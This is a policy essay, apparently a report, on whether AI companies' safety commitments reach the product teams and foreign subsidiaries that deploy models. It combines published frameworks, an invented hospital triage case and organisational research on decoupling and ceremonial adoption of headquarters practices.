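# Do corporate AI safety commitments reach the subsidiaries and teams that deploy models?

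## What do AI companies promise, and who decides on a deployment?

Since about 2016, companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) have published promises about it, nearly always as group-level commitments made in the name of the whole company. Someone else, such as a product team, a foreign subsidiary or a partner with a customer waiting, usually makes the local deployment decision to release, sell, configure or withdraw a particular AI system. These decisions can fail to match the commitments without anyone having lied, a gap that sociologists of organisations call decoupling. Finding out how often this happens in AI requires knowing what the companies promised and who makes the decisions.

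### Four kinds of promise

AI principles are the oldest and vaguest kind of promise. Microsoft has six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It explains them briefly, writing for transparency that "AI systems should be understandable." Other companies' lists are similar. In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, de Laat (2021) searched the web and found 24 companies with real AI expertise that had committed to principles. Nearly all the explicit statements covered at least four of five themes (fairness, transparency, security, privacy, accountability). De Laat also warned that the terms leave much room for interpretation, which is a problem for an engineer who has to apply them to a product.

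An internal responsible-AI standard is supposed to close that gap by turning principles into requirements for staff. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a standard the company rebuilt over the previous year. Its Developer Chapter covers the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft makes, including custom systems for single customers. A new Deployer Chapter covers AI applications from other companies that Microsoft provides to its own employees or to outside users. Some requirements always apply, while others apply only in scenarios such as emotionally sensitive conversation or "agentic" systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence.

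Frontier safety frameworks are narrower. They set out a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models and restricting them when dangerous capabilities appear. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five such capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation of people. Staff rate each model low, medium, high or critical on each capability. A high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards before release, and if no safeguard reduces the risk enough, Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment. The company has not yet published thresholds for loss of control and manipulation, and says it is still researching how to set them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*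 (2026) are similar frameworks, and Anthropic (2026) calls its own a "voluntary framework" for catastrophic risks. The word "voluntary" now needs some qualification, since Microsoft ties the scope of its testing partly to laws in the European Union, California and New York.

An acceptable-use policy is a set of contract terms on what customers may not do with the technology. These terms can apply even when a customer gets the model from another company. For example, Microsoft offers the Grok models, developed by the AI company xAI, on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's published model terms for Foundry require customers to also follow xAI's acceptable-use policy and give xAI the right to enforce it. The other three kinds of promise give no outside party a contractual right like that.

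### The White House and Seoul commitments

Governments have gathered such promises into a common text several times, and two prominent sets date from 2023 and 2024. The earlier set came from the United States, where the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find faults ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect their models' "weights" (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what each model can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep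 these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The commitments cover less than the list suggests, because those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version changed the threshold to the signing company's own most advanced model. Under either wording, the clauses on red-teaming and public reporting largely don't apply to product teams that build on an already released model, as happens in a great many deployments. Wang and colleagues, who also scored the companies' compliance, criticize the commitments for having no mechanism to monitor implementation and for being the same for every company, whatever its place in the supply chain. As a result, firms that hardly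 develop models promised to protect model weights.

The second set of commitments comes from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each signatory promises to publish a safety framework for severe risks, to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and in extreme cases "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that researches the safety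 of frontier models.

The Seoul clause most relevant to deployment is probably the signatories' promise to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for carrying out the other commitments. The White House list mostly lacks such promises about a company's internal organisation. The Seoul clause leaves each company free to choose which unit gets the role and the money.

### Who decides, step by step

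A corporate group consists of a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls, often in other countries. Its business units are divisions that cut across these legal boundaries and may or may not be separate companies. Product teams within the business units build and maintain particular systems. The customer is outside the group, as is the model supplier when the group did not train the model itself.

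In an invented case, the health division of a software group based in Canada makes a program that sorts patients' messages to a hospital by urgency, using a language model from an American supplier. A Polish subsidiary sells the program to a chain of hospitals in Poland.

The supplier's executives make the first decision when they approve the model for release, months earlier and without considering Polish hospitals. Their frontier safety framework applies to this decision. Then a product manager in the Canadian health division picks this model over two others because it is cheap and handles Polish well. The model comes with the supplier's acceptable-use policy.

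The product must then pass the release gate, a review before launch. The product team first fills in a form. At Microsoft, employees answer a small set of factual questions and software then routes them to the matching requirements, so the first judgement of a product's risk depends on answers from people who want to launch it. Microsoft added quality controls to the process in the same overhaul. It would very likely class a program that ranks patients as a "Sensitive Use", a category that includes systems which prioritise access to healthcare, and send it to specialist reviewers. In the invented group, the central responsible-AI office reviews the program and asks for one condition: a nurse must read, within an hour, every message that the program marks as not urgent. The head of the health division accepts the condition and signs.

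Engineers at the Warsaw subsidiary then connect the program to the hospitals' records, translate the instructions and set the score above which a message counts as urgent. During the trial the hospitals complain of too many alerts, so the engineers raise that score. That change may well matter more to patients than the choice of model did. The central office reviewed the program at its old setting, and nobody in Canada has to approve the new one.

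The subsidiary's sales director signs the contract. The lawyers insist on including the supplier's acceptable-use policy as an annex. The condition about the nurse becomes a recommendation because the hospitals are short of nurses. From then on, the hospital managers decide how their staff use the program.

Monitoring is the step where the power to act is most separated from the information needed to act. The hospitals can see what happens to patients, the subsidiary sees support requests, the division in Canada sees usage figures, and the supplier sees at most some traffic to its model. Any of the four could stop the service. Hospital staff are best placed to notice harm, but they have published no AI principles and may not know about the group's.

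Real companies also split decisions in this way. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that a joint board with OpenAI, then its main supplier of frontier models, reviewed the most capable models before their first release, and that Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of each model as part of a product. Microsoft also reviews systems built for individual customers. Of the more than 450 Sensitive Use cases that its reviewers handled in the year to June 2026, nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

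### Which of these people do the policies cover?

The White House text refers throughout to "companies" and the Seoul text to "organisations", and neither mentions subsidiaries. The Seoul text defines a signatory's "home government" as the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and gives home governments a role in setting thresholds and assessing risks. It gives no comparable role to the government of a country where a subsidiary sells the system.

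Microsoft writes that its frontier framework "governs first party frontier model development". The framework also covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The light adaptation that a sales subsidiary does for a customer would fall far below that threshold. The framework provides for passing information to Microsoft's own teams and to outside developers and deployers. Under the framework, executive officers "or their delegates" make the final decision on a model's release. It does not mention subsidiaries or affiliates. Microsoft leaves risks that depend on the use, the place and the local law to its broader governance programme, which it says applies to all AI it develops and deploys.

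That programme follows Microsoft's internal standard, which clearly covers internal use and custom systems. Its reviewers also work with the teams that build solutions for customers and partners. But Microsoft assigns duties by type of technology and by role, developer or deployer, and organises oversight by division: a council of corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions, then division-level leaders, then "champions" in the product groups. A foreign subsidiary would presumably be covered through its division, so its oversight would depend a good deal on how firmly the division runs its foreign offices.

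The contract terms are more precise on this point. Meta's licence for its Llama models, as Microsoft passes it on, sets a limit of 700 million monthly users, counting those of the customer "or its affiliates" (companies in the same group). The clause concerns commercial scale, not safety, but it shows that lawyers can draft terms that cover a whole corporate group.

A policy that doesn't mention subsidiaries may still apply to them, because a group can extend its rules through internal instructions that it never publishes. Subsidiaries can also adopt principles before their parent does. De Laat listed the AI laboratory DeepMind separately from its owner, Google, partly because DeepMind had issued its own principles long before Google did.

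### What it would mean for a promise to reach a team

"Reach" can mean several things, and a company that has achieved one of them may be tempted to claim the others. A five-rung ladder helps to separate these meanings when sorting the evidence, though it is not an established scale.

1. The team knows the rule. The best evidence would be to ask people, without warning, what the rule requires in the case on their desk. Training records are weaker. Microsoft reports that 99% of employees have completed its latest conduct course, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, and this shows that they sat through it.
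2. The team performs the procedure. Here the evidence is in the files: risk assessments, test results and approvals, all with dates before the launch. Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, so the procedure certainly runs at scale. To know whether teams skip it, an auditor would need a list of everything that went out.
3. The team values the rule. Confidential interviews and surveys can show this, and so can conduct when no one is checking, for instance when engineers report a problem that the form did not ask about.
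4. The team decides differently because of the rule. This takes a record of launches that somebody stopped, delayed or narrowed, and some reason to think they would otherwise have gone ahead. Microsoft's case study of its image generators comes close. Testers noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children whom the user had not asked for, and the team tightened the filter although it would now block some harmless pictures as well. But Microsoft chose the example, and a team with no standard at all might have done the same for fear of the headlines. Comparing similar teams with and without the rule, or one team before and after it, would be more convincing.
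5. The outcome improves. That calls for rates of harm among the people whom the system affects, set against how much they use it. Raw incident counts are hard to read. More than 600 of the reports that Microsoft's security response centre received in 2025 became full AI safety or security cases, and such a number can grow because products get worse, because more people use them, or because more outsiders go looking for faults.

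The rungs don't have to come in this order. A gate that technically blocks a launch will change a team's decisions even if the team resents it. Believing in the rule may not be enough, because a team can still lose the argument to a sales director. The Warsaw engineers in the invented case could have finished the course, filed every form and cared a great deal about patients, and might still have raised the urgency score, because no one had told them that changing a setting counted as a new deployment.

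## Why do organisations adopt policies they do not carry out?

Sociologists studied this problem long before anyone wrote AI principles, mostly in schools, hospitals and government agencies. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gave the explanation that most later research builds on or disputes. In this account, the gap between rule and practice is common and fairly stable, and most of the people involved do not think they are doing anything wrong.

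### Keeping the structure apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan distinguish an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. The formal structure consists of the offices and departments on the organisation chart and the official goals and policies that link them. Earlier theorists, following Max Weber, had assumed that organisations build formal structures because these structures coordinate complicated work well. But researchers who observed organisations repeatedly found broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control anything. If the structure often fails to coordinate the work, organisations must have some other reason for wanting it.

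Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations adopt such policies because outsiders expect them to. A society comes to regard certain offices, professions and procedures as the proper way to pursue a purpose, and an organisation without them looks negligent. They call these beliefs "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that the procedures work, so a myth in this sense can be true. One of their examples is an economic analysis that nobody in a company reads, understands or believes. It still reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Organisations that adopt the expected structures gain legitimacy, which brings them money and better odds of survival.

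The structures an organisation adopts to meet outside expectations can conflict with its work. Some are expensive. A university that hires a Nobel laureate, for example, gains prestige but gets less teaching for its money. General rules also fit some cases badly, as when a government curriculum doesn't suit the pupils in a class. And because different outsiders expect different things, an organisation that tries to please them all ends up with contradictory rules.

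When formal rules don't fit the work, managers have several options, all of them poor. They can reject the structure and lose support. They can follow the rules rigidly and cut themselves off from the outside world, but staff and customers will eventually lose patience. They can openly admit that the rules don't fit, but then they lose the legitimacy they wanted from them. Or they can promise reform, but then they would be conceding that the present arrangement is unacceptable.

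Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations keep their formal structure but let the work depart from it, which they call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and don't watch them closely. They keep goals vague and count activity instead of results. Hospitals, for example, treat patients and try to ignore their cure rates. Staff resolve the contradictions informally. Careful inspection would expose the gap between structure and work, so managers keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ritual. Outsiders tend to cooperate. Accrediting agencies, boards and governments accept credentials at face value, partly because that gives them a more stable relationship with the organisation than checking would.

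In Meyer and Rowan's account, an organisation can adopt a policy it does not carry out without anyone lying. People assume that their colleagues act in good faith, and committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Meyer and Rowan write that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent".

The theory fits best where outsiders can't easily judge the output. Customers can inspect a car and reject it, but it is much harder to show that a school has produced a faulty graduate. AI products fall in between because some of their qualities are easier to judge than others. A hospital notices within a day that a program is slow, but it might need years of good records to find out that the program serves one group of patients worse than another. Managers therefore probably watch a product team's speed and costs more closely than its fairness.

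Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal policies but different practices. De Laat found that AI companies' principles cover nearly the same themes, which fits the first half of that prediction, although companies could also have converged on those principles because they are sensible. Meyer and Rowan suggested how others might test the theory but offered no new data.

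### Unused policies and useless ones

By 2012, outsiders were demanding much more accountability and transparency, and organisations were under growing pressure to carry out their policies. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) therefore distinguishes two gaps. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a formal policy but does not follow it in daily work. In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy, but it does not produce the intended result.

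The invented Polish hospitals can illustrate both kinds of decoupling. It would be policy–practice decoupling if messages marked "not urgent" went unread because the contract weakened the central office's condition about the nurse. It would be means–ends decoupling if the contract kept the condition and the nurses read every message on time, but had ten seconds for each, saw the label "not urgent" and agreed with it. The group could then show an auditor a complete log while patients with chest pain waited as long as before.

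The White House promise to protect model weights is close to a real example, because the signatories that hardly develop models can keep it in full without making anyone safer.

Closing the first gap may widen the second. A head office that wants every team to comply will tend to write uniform, concrete rules and attach strong incentives to them, which leaves local staff less room to deal with unusual features of their product. Wijen made a similar argument about sustainability standards. In a commentary on it, *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) questioned whether the term "decoupling" should be used so broadly. Their doubt is reasonable, because an honest policy that fails through lack of knowledge has little in common with one that nobody tried to follow. The broader use is still worth keeping for AI, since many of the methods that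 safety policies prescribe are unproven.

### Promises that the top makes and breaks

To measure policy–practice decoupling, researchers need a promise they can check against numbers. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied share repurchase programmes, in which a company buys back its own shares, returning cash to shareholders. The board approves a plan to buy a specific number of shares and the company announces it, but the plan doesn't set dates for the purchases. Anyone with the right database can compare the number of shares authorised with the number bought.

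Westphal and Zajac compared the share buyback plans adopted by 412 large and medium-sized American companies with the shares they actually bought. The study covered 1985 to 1991, when investors were pressing managers to show that they answered to shareholders. The companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In an average year with a plan open, a company bought 9% of the shares available under it, though purchases could stretch over several years. By the study's measure of companies' earlier plans, an average of 57% of the shares were left unbought.

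Westphal and Zajac predicted that companies would buy back less stock where the chief executive dominated the board, because chief executives would rather control the cash themselves. They measured dominance by the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the proportion of directors appointed after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more dominant chief executives did buy less. Companies also bought less if they shared directors with companies that had left their own plans unfulfilled, especially if the chief executive was powerful, which suggests that executives learn from one another what they can get away with. The effects were small, though, with one standard deviation more power for the chief executive associated with about 0.4 percentage points less buying a year, against the average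 of 9%.

A company can have innocent reasons for not buying back shares it said it would. Westphal and Zajac mention lawsuits, price wars and unexpected research projects, but answer that such accidents should be unrelated to who controls the board. This is a good defence of the overall pattern, though it doesn't help in judging a single company. The finance professor David Ikenberry took a milder view of buybacks in general. *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) reports his finding that some companies announce purchases they never plan to make, but that these phantom programmes are rare and most programmes have sound economic motives. The two views differ partly because Westphal and Zajac treat every unbought share as a degree of decoupling, whereas a phantom programme is one the company never meant to carry out.

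Investors seem to have rewarded the announcement itself. Boards adopted long-term incentive plans to tie chief executives' pay to shareholders' interests, but Westphal and Zajac found that 54% of the plans never granted any shares. In a later study of more than 400 companies over ten years, *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), they found that stockholders could react favourably even to plans that companies did not use. Adopting a symbolic plan also made more substantial reforms less likely. If AI policies work in the same way, an empty policy could be worse than none, because it would reduce the pressure for a real one.

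The same executives announce a buyback and decide whether to carry it out. The result therefore applies best to AI promises that executives make and can break themselves, such as a promise of staff and computing power for a safety team, and much less to engineers in Warsaw who change a setting.

### Rules that nobody has defined

The US Civil Rights Act banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Lauren Edelman's 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, argued that this left organisations to work out what the term meant and to measure their own compliance. They could respond with visible structures such as written policies and equal-opportunity officers. Westphal and Zajac recount a case that Edelman and colleagues described in 1991, in which the affirmative action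 officer at a small liberal arts college issued policy statements that matched the legal requirements but preserved discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) traces how judges came to defer to symbolic compliance, so that employers' own interpretation of the law became part of it. Meyer and Rowan had noticed that powerful organisations try to write their procedures into society's rules, and Edelman describes one way this can happen.

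AI principles leave even more undefined than the Act did. When a company promises that its systems will be understandable, its own staff decide whether a page of documentation is enough. A team can then satisfy the company's reading of the principle even if a patient cannot tell why the program ranked her message last. A regulator who later needs a standard may well start from what companies already do.

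### Evasion and muddle

The executives Westphal and Zajac studied knew what they were doing, or could have known. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) doubted that this was typical of large companies, whose managers often disagree and rarely act together. For *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, they studied 17 multinationals in seven industries. They chose the companies in pairs and trios that were similar in size and reach but differed in how well they carried out their policies on corporate social responsibility (CSR). Between late 2005 and early 2007 they interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, including campaigners, regulators and union representatives.

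The 17 companies were nearly identical on paper. All of them published ethical codes and reported on their social and environmental performance, and 16 had joined the United Nations Global Compact, a pledge of responsible conduct whose signatories monitor themselves. The one company that had not joined was among the best at carrying out its policy.

Crilly and colleagues scored each company on four conditions:

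- how easily companies in its industry could hide poor practice
- how far outsiders agreed on what the industry owed society
- whether its managers saw CSR more as an opportunity or as a way to reduce risk
- how far those managers agreed about the company's responsibilities

They then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which identifies combinations of conditions that reliably occur with an outcome, and found two that occurred with decoupling.

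Three companies, Consumption, Miner and Energetic (all pseudonyms), deliberately avoided carrying out their corporate social responsibility (CSR) policies. Their managers saw CSR mainly as a way to reduce risk, disagreed about it, and worked in industries where outsiders could see little. All three companies had put their CSR staff in communications or corporate relations. An Energetic manager described the attitude as "I do things well and I tell them even better." Miner's head of compliance wanted to do more for safety and the environment, but colleagues thought the spending was bad for profits.

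The other was muddle, which Crilly and colleagues call emergent decoupling. At Silicon, Technic and Scientific, managers disagreed among themselves about what CSR required, as did outsiders, and regions or business units had considerable freedom. Concealment can't explain the gap, because outsiders could observe these companies fairly well. Scientific's headquarters wanted a single standard everywhere but could not get the business units to reproduce it. At Technic, an environmental campaigner who had visited factories in China thought headquarters knew too little about conditions there, and another outsider said the middle managers applying the policy lacked the skills to measure results.

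Whether such a gap between policy and practice is unintended depends on whose intentions are considered. A regional head at Silicon withdrew from a project with an education ministry, presumably on purpose, citing a lack of local acceptance. Crilly and colleagues recognise that local managers may choose their practice deliberately while the company's leaders neither want it nor know about it. This may be the study's most useful finding for a corporate group with many subsidiaries, because it means a subsidiary can deliberately breach a policy that head office sincerely supports.

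Companies carried out their policies consistently if managers saw business opportunities in them or agreed on what the company owed society. But agreement was not always enough. Managers at a company called Resource agreed on a narrow view of its duties and gave corporate social responsibility few resources.

The study bases each route to decoupling on only three companies. Together, the two routes account for just over half of the decoupling in the sample (a "coverage" of 0.58). Because the researchers observed one short period, they could not tell whether disagreement led to neglect or resulted from it, and they call for studies that follow companies over time. Executives also have an obvious motive to describe a deliberate choice as confusion, although several were very frank.

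Crilly and colleagues judged that high-technology companies had little scope to hide poor practice because outsiders were well informed. That judgement probably doesn't apply to AI. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, but they can't see how a subsidiary has configured a custom system inside a hospital. AI groups may therefore have both the secrecy that allows evasion and the disagreement that leads to muddled implementation.

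### How a symbol can become real

All of this research treats decoupling as a fixed state or, at most, a persistent gap between policy and practice. Two studies from 2010 each followed a single organisation long enough to see the gap close, which Hallett called recoupling.

In *The Myth Incarnate*, Hallett reported on two years of observation in an urban elementary school. Accountability was already the official ideal, but teachers had long run their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal took the ideal literally and began to supervise classrooms. Teaching came to match the policy more closely, and the teachers called the result "turmoil". They lost routines that had made sense to them, no longer knew what others expected of them, and turned against the principal. The study suggests that managers might tolerate a gap between policy and practice because the people whose work has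 to change may fight back.

In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik studied a government agency in a post-Communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure to satisfy outsiders, while senior officials went on dividing up the money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the officials hired people who could operate the procedure, and these recruits believed in it. As the recruits grew in number and influence, the agency began to set its budget by the procedure instead of the officials' judgement.

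A manager with authority forced the change in the school, and hiring brought it about in the agency. Two organisations are too few to establish how often either happens, but they show that a policy adopted insincerely can still change what an organisation does, which Meyer and Rowan's theory gives little reason to expect. What happened in the agency could also happen at an AI company that hired responsible-AI specialists largely for show, provided that the specialists didn't leave in frustration and gained some authority over launches beyond an advisory role.

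Sometimes an organisation has not carried out a policy because the policy is still new. Capital, a bank in the Crilly study, had a mediocre record even though it had the features that usually went with good implementation. It had adopted its CSR policy only in 2004, about a year before the interviews began, and its later ratings suggest that practice was catching up with the policy.

### Cynical or merely unfinished?

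At the time of the interviews, Capital would have looked much like a company that didn't intend to carry out its policy. Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether a company means to carry out a new AI policy, because either way the company will publish the text, announce an office and say that the work is under way. Several kinds of evidence might help, though none is decisive.

The date a company adopted a policy is the easiest evidence to get. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that early adopters were more likely to use their plans in earnest, while later adopters were more likely to be seeking legitimacy. By that test, a company that published AI principles after its competitors deserves more suspicion. But this is a tendency across many companies and may not hold for a particular one. Capital, for example, adopted late but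 seems to have intended to carry out its policy.

Where the responsible office sits in the company is more informative. All three evasive companies kept CSR close to public relations, while the companies whose managers agreed on their duties gave it to units with links across the business. Money, targets and managers' bonuses are further clues, but no single one is necessary. Edible, a food company, carried out its policy thoroughly without tying most managers' bonuses to it.

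How a company treats inspection is probably a better test. If Meyer and Rowan are right, an organisation that depends on appearances will avoid collecting data that could embarrass it. A company that is only behind schedule has some reason to let outsiders in, since they can't otherwise tell it from one that is faking. Crilly and colleagues saw signs of this at Power, a company in the energy industry, where hiding is easy. An outside group said Power gave it more information than any other energy company did. The test can still give the wrong answer, because a sincere company may keep its files closed on its lawyers' advice.

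Deadlines would help most, and companies could easily set them. Westphal and Zajac could measure buybacks because each plan named a quantity, but the plans gave no date, so it was still arguable whether a company had broken its word or was just slow. Microsoft may well be working hard on its missing thresholds for loss of control and manipulation, but without a date, outsiders can't tell whether they are late or will never come.

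The right remedy depends on why a policy isn't carried out. Exposure or a fine may move a company that is evading its own policy, but won't help confused middle managers understand what to do. Crilly and colleagues warn that aggressive campaigning can backfire if it leads executives to treat the whole subject as a risk and comply only with the letter of the rules. Evasion and confusion can also occur in the same corporate group. Headquarters may sincerely support the policy while a subsidiary files the forms without believing in them, and an investigator who interviewed only headquarters would miss the problem.

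## How do headquarters rules travel to subsidiaries?

For more than two decades, researchers have studied what happens when the headquarters of a multinational corporation orders its foreign subsidiaries to use a practice it values. They ask how much of the practice each subsidiary adopts, and why some adopt more than others. One familiar case is a subsidiary that files the forms without believing in them, which researchers usually call ceremonial adoption. The research covered practices such as quality management, financial reporting and corporate social responsibility, not AI, so the findings apply to an AI rule only if it works in a similar way.

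### Doing it and believing in it

Much of this work starts from Kostova's 1999 model. *Practice adoption in MNCs* (Kunisch, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, 2026) quotes the model's definition of a transfer, in which the rules spread to the receiving unit and the employees there come to see value in them. The transfer has fully succeeded when staff take the practice for granted and think of it as part of their organisation's identity.

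Kostova therefore judged adoption on two dimensions. Implementation is how far the unit follows the formal rules, which an observer can see in what people do. Internalisation is how far its people believe in the practice and value it. Suppose the Canadian group in the invented case orders every subsidiary to file a risk assessment before a launch. The Warsaw office has implemented the rule if its assessments are complete and on time. It has internalised the rule if an engineer about to raise the urgency score thinks of the assessment even though no instruction mentions scores.

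Kostova looked at three levels for obstacles to transferring a practice from a parent company to a subsidiary. The practice may not suit the laws and habits of the host country. The subsidiary as an organisation may be unused to change in general or to this kind of change. The people who have to introduce the practice may distrust the parent company or resent another programme from it. Some managers adopt only the parts they think their colleagues will accept. Others tell headquarters that they have implemented a practice when they haven't, sometimes without intending to mislead anyone.

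Implementation and internalisation correspond to the second and third rungs of the ladder described earlier, so even top scores on both would not show that any launch was handled differently.

### One company in ten countries

Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, tested a model of this kind on a quality management programme. They surveyed 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 locations of one multinational across ten countries. Including ordinary employees strengthened the design, because managers report to headquarters and have the most to lose by admitting that nobody uses the programme.

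The two dimensions were measured separately. Kunisch and colleagues, who later reused the scales with small changes, describe nine items for implementation and seven for internalisation, each rated from one to seven. The implementation items ask, for example, whether the practice is fully operational and whether employees use it as intended. The internalisation items ask whether respondents would put in more effort than their job normally demands to help the practice succeed, whether they care about its future, and whether they find it hard to agree with. A respondent can honestly give high scores for implementation and low scores for internalisation.

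Kostova and Roth expected two groups of influences to matter, because a subsidiary has to satisfy both its parent and its host country. They called this position institutional duality. On the host country's side, a practice has an easier time where the law supports it, where people already understand it, and where they think it proper. On the parent's side, Kostova and Roth considered three features of the relationship:

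- dependence, meaning how much the subsidiary needs the parent's money, technology or goodwill
- trust, meaning whether its people believe that the parent is competent and means well
- identification, meaning whether they feel that they belong to the parent company as well as to the local one

Dependence on the parent gives a subsidiary a reason to comply where the parent can see it. Trust in the parent and identification with it give employees a reason to think the practice is worthwhile. Kostova and Roth found general support for this model and specified conditions that lead to ceremonial adoption, in which a subsidiary follows a practice without believing in its value. For example, a subsidiary that needs its parent but distrusts it, in a country where the practice makes little sense to people, would have to comply but have no reason to value the practice.

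However, a survey can't settle whether trust in the parent helps a practice take hold, a practice that works well raises trust in the parent, or both. The result also comes from a single company, whose units had presumably all heard the same case for the programme.

### The adopter who does everything right

Combining the two dimensions gives four kinds of adopter.

| Adopter | Implementation | Internalisation | How the invented Warsaw office might behave |
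|---|---|---|---|
| Active | High | High | Files every risk assessment and writes a new one when it changes a setting |
| Ceremonial | High | Low | Files every risk assessment and regards it as paperwork for Canada |
| Assent | Low | High | Agrees that assessments matter but has nobody free to write them |
| Minimal | Low | Low | Files an assessment if Canada asks twice |

A ceremonial adopter does carry out the procedure, although the word "ceremonial" can easily suggest an empty show. Its files contain assessments written by a qualified person and dated before the launch. Meyer and Rowan described a different condition, in which daily work departs from the formal policy. An auditor who compared the policy with the files would catch a minimal adopter but would correctly pass a ceremonial one, because the required files are there.

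Employees can follow many rules, such as those for expense forms, well enough without believing in them. Belief matters more when a rule can't list every situation it is meant to cover, because someone has to notice the unlisted ones and act without instructions. AI policies have many such gaps. The Warsaw engineers who raised the urgency score broke no written rule, so someone who followed the policy without believing in it would have had no reason to look further.

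Assent and ceremonial adopters need different help. More training and speeches about values would be wasted on an assent adopter, which already agrees with the rules but lacks staff, and money would be wasted on a ceremonial adopter, which has enough staff but thinks following the rules is pointless.

Studies don't always use these labels consistently. Kunisch and colleagues mostly follow the meanings in the table, but in one supplementary analysis they swap two of them, so that "ceremonial" describes units with low implementation and high internalisation. Comparing figures on ceremonial adoption across papers therefore requires checking which definition each paper uses.

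Ceremonial adoption can also protect the subsidiary, which satisfies its parent by performing the practice but avoids conflict with local staff, customers or officials by not taking it too seriously. Fushimi (2024), in *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations*, examined how the overseas offices of a government development agency create, maintain and lose this protection over time. If the protection can fail, ceremonial adoption isn't necessarily stable. A scandal or a new inspector might force an office to choose between satisfying its parent and satisfying these local groups.

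The strength of the two pulls probably depends on the countries and on the rule. *Institutional duality and human resource management practice in foreign subsidiaries of multinationals* (2021) draws on a survey of 1,196 firms in ten countries and argues that subsidiaries' use of personnel practices varies with the combination of home and host country and with the practice. If so, a company whose Polish office cooperated on data protection could not assume that the office would also cooperate on a rule about monitoring employees with AI.

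### Peers, and the limits of attention

Subsidiaries also watch one another. In *Practice implementation within a multidivisional firm*, Jacqueminet (2020) studies a single company and proposes that a unit will implement a new CSR practice more fully under three conditions: headquarters presses harder for it, other units have already taken similar action, and the unit sees the practice as consistent with its own values. People at headquarters can easily overlook the second condition because they tend to think of a policy as reaching each subsidiary separately. A unit that sees other units ignoring the policy may conclude that headquarters isn't serious about it.

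An earlier study, *Peer conformity, attention, and heterogeneous implementation of practices in MNEs* (Durand and Jacqueminet, 2015), followed 25 practices on three CSR issues across 101 subsidiaries of one multinational. It assumes that a subsidiary must divide its limited attention between the demands of headquarters and those of local outsiders. The study found that subsidiaries that paid more attention to the demands implemented more, and that the conduct of peers, both sister subsidiaries and other local companies, helped to explain why subsidiaries differed so much.

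Part of the peer effect was imitation, with subsidiaries treating a practice as proper because respectable peers had adopted it. But Durand and Jacqueminet also saw a more calculating response, in which a subsidiary treats its peers as competitors and decides what to attend to accordingly. The two motives can lead to different decisions. If a rival in Warsaw publishes an AI safety review, the local office may write its own because reviews are now normal, or it may decide that the rival already leads on safety and compete on price instead.

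Limited attention is a problem for AI policies because staff already have to follow rules on privacy, bribery and export controls and meet sales targets. Another policy gives them more to do without giving them more time. Both studies concern CSR, though, where units could often postpone a practice with few consequences. A release gate that blocks the launch until somebody completes the review gets attention whether or not neighbouring units complete their own reviews.

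### Strict rules, visits and confident managers

A subsidiary, like a headquarters, is made up of people who can act differently, so its response to an order depends a lot on the manager who receives it. Kunisch and colleagues studied these managers in a company with headquarters in Switzerland and about 14,000 employees. Headquarters had told its subsidiaries in six European countries to adopt 24 practices, including a financial reporting procedure, a customer database and some corporate social responsibility initiatives. In the spring of 2013, the researchers sent two surveys to the 159 managers responsible for adopting the practices, and 130 replied.

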